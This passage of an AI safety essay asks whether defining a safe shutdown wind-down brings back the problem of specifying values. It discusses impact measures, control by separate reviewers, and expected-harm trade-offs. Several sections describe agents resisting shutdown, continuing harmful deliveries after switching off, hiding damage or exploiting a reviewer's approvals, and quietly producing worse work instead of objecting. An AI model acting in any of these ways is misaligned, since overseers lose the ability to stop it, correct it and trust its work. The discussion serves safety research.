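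This matters for shutdown because a shutdown signal is also an unexpected update in the middle of a task. A model that handles such updates badly may choose a poor way to wind down even if it has good instructions for doing so. But these tasks produced only an answer, so the results cannot show how an interrupted agent affects its surroundings. The experiment also covered only openly released models, because the commercial services did not allow this kind of interruption.

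Researchers have tested whether language models obstruct their own shutdown, which is a different question from what state an agent leaves its work in when it stops.

A more direct experiment would send a stop signal at a random point in a task with lasting effects. The experimenters would cut the agent off at once in some runs and allow it five more actions in others. They would compare what was left undone or broken, such as duplicate orders, locked files or incomplete payments. If the five extra actions did not reduce the damage, an instant halt would be the better choice, because it requires no trust in the agent.

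The experimenters would have to inspect the websites and files directly. In the agent-harness test described earlier, the software reported a command as aborted while it was still running, so a log of successful stops would be weak evidence. They would also have to decide beforehand which leftovers count as damage, because a half-written report is usually harmless but not if it is due in court that day.

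## Does defining safe shutdown bring back the problem of specifying values?

Defining a safe stop requires some information about what people value, but often far less than a full account. How much it requires depends mainly on what the agent could affect while it winds down. The case that it brings back the whole value specification problem runs as follows:

1. Whether a stop is safe depends on which of its effects count as harm.
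2. Which effects count as harm depends on what people value.
3. So a shutdown goal, U_S, that rewards safe stops has to encode human values.
4. Designers fitted the shutdown button because they could not specify human values.
5. So they cannot specify U_S either.

### Testing the steps

Step 1 holds for any agent in the middle of a task, because a goal that rewards only being off gives the same reward whether the agent drops a beam it is holding or lowers it before shutting down.

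Step 2 is also hard to deny. In a 2021 interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, the host, Daniel Filan, compared two changes to the weather. A butterfly that flaps its wings may alter all the weather on Earth a year later, but that probably shouldn't count as a side effect, whereas deliberately steering a hurricane into a major city should. Both are large physical changes, but they differ because people care about the city.

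The argument weakens at step 3, because a rule can depend on human values without containing them. A speed limiter on a lorry reflects somebody's judgement about how many deaths to accept in return for faster deliveries, but the device stores only a number. In the same way, engineers use their values when they decide that a crane should shut down with its load on clear ground, its brakes on and its motors off. The crane then only has to check positions and switches. This works in situations like the ones the engineers had in mind, but in others the crane can satisfy the physical rule and still produce a result they would not want.

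Step 4 is true of human values as a whole, but designers may be able to write down part of them. Step 5 follows only if a safe stop requires all of them. The argument supports the weaker conclusion that U_S needs enough information about values to rank the outcomes the agent could bring about during its wind-down.

That can still be a lot. Soares and colleagues warned that a duty to dispose of dangerous materials is prone to perverse instantiation. They don't explain the remark, but their paper includes a real case of an unforeseen solution. Two researchers used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One resulting design used the tracks on its circuit board as a radio to pick up signals from nearby computers.

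An agent told to dispose of dangerous materials could surprise its designers in at least as many ways. Diesel is dangerous, and so are the radioactive isotopes that hospitals need to treat patients. "Dispose" might mean bury, burn or give away. To rule out the bad readings, designers would have to specify which risks are worth accepting and who may bear them. An instruction to close the valves on three named tanks raises far fewer of these questions, because the designers have already answered them for those tanks.

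### The dispute over value-free impact measures

Impact measures once looked like a way around step 2, since a formula that scores change might be written without specifying what people care about. Turner argued for keeping values out of impact measures. If a measure did take account of values and worked reliably everywhere, an agent told to minimise it would do what people want, so whoever built the measure would already have solved the problem of aligning AI with human values.

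The argument comes from a list of criteria that Turner no longer endorses, and he made it conditional on the measure showing which changes are good. A wind-down only requires a measure that shows which changes are bad. If U_S penalises harm and gives no credit for improvements, an agent that maximises it might leave a site without hurting anybody, but it would have no reason to finish the building or cure a disease. Such a U_S captures much less than alignment requires, but one that identified every harm in every situation would still capture a large part of it, so the argument has some force against a U_S meant to work everywhere.

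Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, doubts that an impact measure can be free of human values, prevent every catastrophe and still let an AI do useful work, though he doesn't claim to have proved this. One of his examples is AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. If people had cared enormously about staying better than machines at Go, AlphaGo would have been a catastrophe, and a measure with no information about values could not have identified it as one. Turner replied that people don't have goals like that, and that nobody had yet described a terrible outcome with a small objective impact.

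Shah also showed that the problem becomes easy if usefulness doesn't matter. Suppose an agent can earn at most 1 from its task and gets a penalty of 2 for anything except doing nothing. It will do nothing, whatever people value. Nobody expects useful work from an agent after someone presses the shutdown button, but an agent holding a beam over a road still needs to put it down safely, and this penalty forbids that. Designers can give up usefulness only if the agent is already safe to halt, in which case they don't need a wind-down.

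Armstrong reached a similar view after several failed attempts. In *Simplified preferences needed; simplified preferences sufficient* (2019), he imagines an AI with four outputs. Three turn on coloured lights, and the fourth either turns on a yellow light or starts a nuclear war (its makers can't remember which). Anyone would call the war the high-impact result, but a utility function could penalize a yellow light in that room so heavily that it would rank the war as the cautious choice. Real proposals implicitly rule out such functions. An agent can't reverse its effect on the air currents in a room any more than it can unbreak a vase, so a measure that protects vases and ignores air currents reflects a human view of what matters.

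Krakovna largely accepts this. In the AXRP interview, she agreed with Shah that a useful measure probably can't be value-free. She discussed Armstrong's example of an agent that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool, which people may not mind unless the water is special in some way. But she argues that a measure can include some information about preferences and still need less of it than a general method for learning values. Designers can put this information in the way the measure describes the world or in the weights it gives to different losses. In a written exchange with Armstrong, she added that an agent could infer some preferences from how people have left their surroundings. For instance, it could infer from a barrier around a pit that people don't want anyone to fall in.

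Krakovna calls the approach "minimalistic value alignment", but she isn't certain that it is easier than learning values in general. In a 2019 discussion titled *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, Vaniver argued that it might not be, because splitting a problem in two helps only if the parts don't depend on each other, and anyone who could define impact properly might need to have solved alignment already. Krakovna's best answer is that if the low-impact part of a goal is written separately, people may be able to read it and see what it protects. Being able to check the goal matters more for shutdown than for most other goals, since people can't press the shutdown button again to correct a mistake in it.

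Recent work has moved toward her position. Overman and Bayati's version of attainable utility preservation accepts any scoring function, so designers can score harm directly without needing a neutral definition of change.

### Is the smaller problem much easier?

Armstrong thinks a low-impact agent needs some human values, but he argues that supplying them is "strictly easier" than writing a full utility function. People disagree deeply about morality, but people of almost every political and cultural background would tell a cautious robot to avoid breaking vases and not to worry about disturbing air currents. One definition of low impact could therefore suit many sets of values.

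This is a good reason to think that U_S needs less than U_N, but it doesn't show that the smaller amount is easy to write down. Almost everybody agrees on which animals are cats, yet programmers never wrote a good definition of a cat by hand, and computers learned to recognise cats well from examples. Armstrong expects this part to be much harder than the rest of the problem. People also agree less about stopping in difficult cases. After San Francisco's power cut, experts disagreed about whether driverless cars should have more or less human help at dark traffic lights.

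In the comments on Armstrong's article, Shah objected that the yellow-light example draws on every utility function anyone could write, whereas an AI that divides the world into natural features probably wouldn't treat a yellow light as a disaster. He thought informal reasoning could justify confidence in a good result, though not enough to put the chance of failure below one in a billion. If he is right, designers could use examples to teach an agent what a safe stop is, without first defining it perfectly. Whether that confidence is enough depends on how bad a failure could be.

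### A factory arm and an agent with forty projects

A robot arm might move hot castings from a furnace to a cooling rack inside a fence. When someone presses the shutdown button, its gripper is full or empty, the furnace door is open or shut, and a person is inside the fence or not. Engineers could decide on the best stop for each of these eight combinations in an afternoon. They would need a few values, such as that a burned worker is worse than a spoiled casting, but nobody is likely to dispute them. The arm can't reach anything outside the fence, so its shutdown goal can leave out river pollution, privacy and damage to neighbouring buildings.

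An agent might run forty projects, including a drug trial, a company's payroll and a lawsuit, and each could be in any of ten states when people press the shutdown button. If the projects never affect one another, designers have 400 cases to judge. If any two can interact, there are 780 pairs with 100 combinations each, or 78,000 cases. Interactions among three projects would add more.

The judgements also get harder. If the payroll and the trial draw on the same bank account, paying the staff may leave too little for the next delivery of the drug. The agent then has to compare a missed dose with a missed rent payment. Two people who agree on how to stop each project separately may disagree about this, and no trade has a standard procedure for it. In such cases, writing U_S is not much easier than writing U_N, since both require deciding whose interests come first.

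Keeping the wind-down short has limited benefit, because brief actions can have lasting effects. In ten minutes an agent can sell a building or send an email that starts a strike. Restricting which actions the agent can take is more effective. After a press, the arm's controller might accept only six commands. The agent with forty projects might keep its ability to pause work, save records and notify people, but lose its ability to buy, sign or build. U_S doesn't have to rank outcomes that the agent can no longer bring about, so each restriction leaves designers with fewer values to specify. However, a safe ending sometimes needs a forbidden action, such as ordering more of a drug when the patients in the trial will run out tomorrow.

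A person could make that decision. Potham and Harms present human control as an alternative to loading a fixed set of values into a model, partly because values are complex to specify. This may work well for one crane. But if forty projects each raised three questions, one person taking two minutes per question would need four hours, and some of the projects could not wait that long. People can answer more quickly if they have decided the most common cases beforehand, but then they are writing part of U_S.

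### Borrowing the definition of harm

If designers copy U_N's penalties for harm into U_S, the wind-down relies on the part of the agent that people may have pressed the button to stop.

Soares and colleagues illustrate resistance to shutdown with an agent whose programmers tell it to maximise people's internal satisfaction but leave it uncertain about what satisfies them. The agent investigates whether opiates or stimulants work better, starts drugging people, and resists being switched off. Suppose utility indifference had removed the resistance, but U_S used the same measure of satisfaction to decide which ways of stopping were harmful. Cutting off the supply would make people less satisfied, so the agent would count an end to the drugging as harm. It might well arrange for the deliveries to continue after it had switched itself off.

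Making an AI uncertain about people's preferences doesn't necessarily help. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, an article on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a hypothetical AI that was meant to serve human preferences but plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. It might accept a correction to its best guess, blue, but it has no doubts about making paperclips. If its shutdown goal relied on the same idea of what people want, it might prepare for shutdown by checking the paperclips' colour.

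A button press is evidence that the definition is faulty. In an invented example, the definition of harm in U_N is wrong in 50 out of 1,000 agents. People press the button on 40 of those 50 after seeing them do damage, and on 38 of the other 950 for routine reasons. The designers may have been 95% sure of the definition when they started the agents, but it is wrong in 40 of the 78 agents that wind down, or about half, and the wind-down is when it matters. If people instead pressed the button on half of the 950 sound agents, for reasons such as scheduling errors, the faulty share would fall to 40 out of 515, or about 8%.

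A separately written definition avoids this selection effect if its faults are unrelated to those in U_N. If 5% of such definitions are wrong, about 5% of the wind-downs rely on a wrong one, however often people press the button. Turner gave a version of this argument as his other reason for keeping values out of impact measures. Designers want such a measure in case their attempt to specify values fails, so the measure should not fail along with it. Complete separation is hard in practice. The same team may write both definitions or train both on the same examples, and both will rely on the agent's beliefs about where the gas main is.

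Designers can still reduce the overlap. A different team could write U_S and define harm in terms of physical quantities, such as heights, pressures and temperatures, wherever those are good enough. This definition would probably be cruder than the one in U_N, but it may well be safer if people pressed the button because the agent was doing damage.

### Knowing what is safe and acting on it

A capable agent will probably know what people regard as a safe stop, perhaps better than its designers do. The designers could therefore define U_S to favor stopping in whatever way people would consider safe, without listing the hazards.

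Knowing what people value doesn't give the agent a reason to act on it. If U_S gives no weight to rivers, an agent may understand that people would be horrified by a polluted river and use this only to predict when they will try to cut the power. The designers have to make the goal refer to what the agent knows about people's values, and they have to choose that reference carefully. A maximiser rewarded for shutdowns that people consider safe could hide the damage from them or change their minds.

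Experiments with language models show that knowing about a risk and avoiding it can differ widely. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, built 328 test cases from episodes in which agents had done something risky with simulated tools. In one type of case, a user's disk is nearly full, and the agent deletes files without checking whether they matter. The researchers tested each model in three ways:

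- When they described the situation in general terms and asked whether the action was risky, every model recognised the risk in more than 98% of cases.
- When they showed the model a full record of the episode, it recognised the risk in 60.3% to 88.4% of cases, depending on the model.
- When they put the model into the same situation just before the risky action, it acted safely in only 4.8% to 25.6% of cases.

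The tests probably make the gap between recognising a risk and avoiding it look larger than it would be in everyday use. The researchers chose situations in which agents had already gone wrong, and a model that called everything risky would have scored 100% on the first two tests. Another language model judged the third test, and only its highest safety score counted as a pass. The tested models date from 2023 to early 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since. Among the tested models, though, the gap was no smaller in the more capable ones.

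A separate check can use knowledge that a model doesn't apply by itself. Tang and colleagues had a second copy of the same model review each proposed action, given a general description of the situation. On average across eight models, this raised the share of safe behaviour from about 14% to about 69%. Adding safety instructions also helped, but less. Such a reviewer could approve each step of a wind-down without anyone writing a full definition of harm. But the remaining failures are too frequent for a crane over a road, and a copy of the same model is likely to share some of the agent's mistakes. An agent that maximised a faulty U_S would also have a reason to look for steps the reviewer wrongly approves.

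*HarvestBench* (2026) distinguishes between whether a model points out a harm and whether it will accept a loss to avoid it. The benchmark shows a model an animal in its path and the extra fuel it would need to go round. Every model tested drove over wild animals more often than farm animals. A wind-down requires an agent to accept some loss to avoid harm. Even if the agent knows a load could hit someone's dog, U_S must still specify how many minutes of delay are justified to prevent that.

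Language models can also do worse work for a harmful cause without openly objecting. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports an experiment in which models wrote essays, grant abstracts and other texts, in some cases after being told that the work would serve a harmful cause. After the researchers removed outright refusals, judges preferred the texts for harmful causes in 40.5% of comparisons, compared with the 50% expected if quality were equal. An agent whose training led it to regard a particular shutdown as harmful might similarly carry out the wind-down badly instead of objecting, though nobody has tested this.

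### Comparing the worst mistakes

The work in progress limits how much harm an instant halt can do. The beam falls, the mixer sets solid and the patients miss a dose, but the agent does nothing further. During a wind-down, the agent can cause any harm that its abilities and remaining time allow, including through things it sets going before it stops. Since it could also drop the beam, its worst mistake is at least as bad as a halt, and it could be far worse if the agent has money and machinery.

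Suppose an immediate halt would do 1,000 units of harm and a successful wind-down would do 1. If a faulty U_S could lead the agent to do 1,000,000 units of harm, winding down has the lower expected harm only if the chance of that outcome is below about one in a thousand. If designers restrict the agent so that it can do at most 10,000 units, the chance can be almost one in ten. In the example of the borrowed definition, about half the wind-downs relied on a faulty definition. If every fault led to the worst result, even the restricted agent should halt at once in that example, but it should wind down if it had a separate definition that was wrong 5% of the time.

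This bears on the disagreement between Armstrong and Shah about how much certainty is needed. Informal confidence that a definition is right 95% of the time may be enough for a factory arm, but it would be far from enough for an agent whose worst mistake would kill everyone.

Whether a result counts as very bad also depends on the comparison. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes several reference points from earlier research. Some models of over-optimisation compare the result with no optimisation at all, which for a crane roughly means halting. Vanessa Kosoy's proposal compares it with the result of an agent that always delegates to a human. A wind-down can easily do better than a halt and still do much worse than a human crane driver would. If a driver is standing by, handing over the controls may be better than either halting or winding down automatically.

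Switching off an agent could do enormous damage if the agent runs an electricity network or has released machines that copy themselves. An agent with ordinary utility indifference also ignores this danger when choosing what to do. So the agents that are most dangerous to leave running during a wind-down may also be the most dangerous to halt.

People can estimate the harm from a halt more easily than the harm from the worst wind-down, though. A site inspector can list what would fall, burn or flood if every machine lost its controller. To find the worst wind-down, the inspector would have to think of everything a capable optimiser might try under a faulty goal. Designers who cannot do that can still lower the limit on harm by having separate hardware cut off, at the moment of the press, whatever the agent doesn't need for stopping. For example, the crane would keep its hoist and brakes while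 the agent lost its bank account and internet access.
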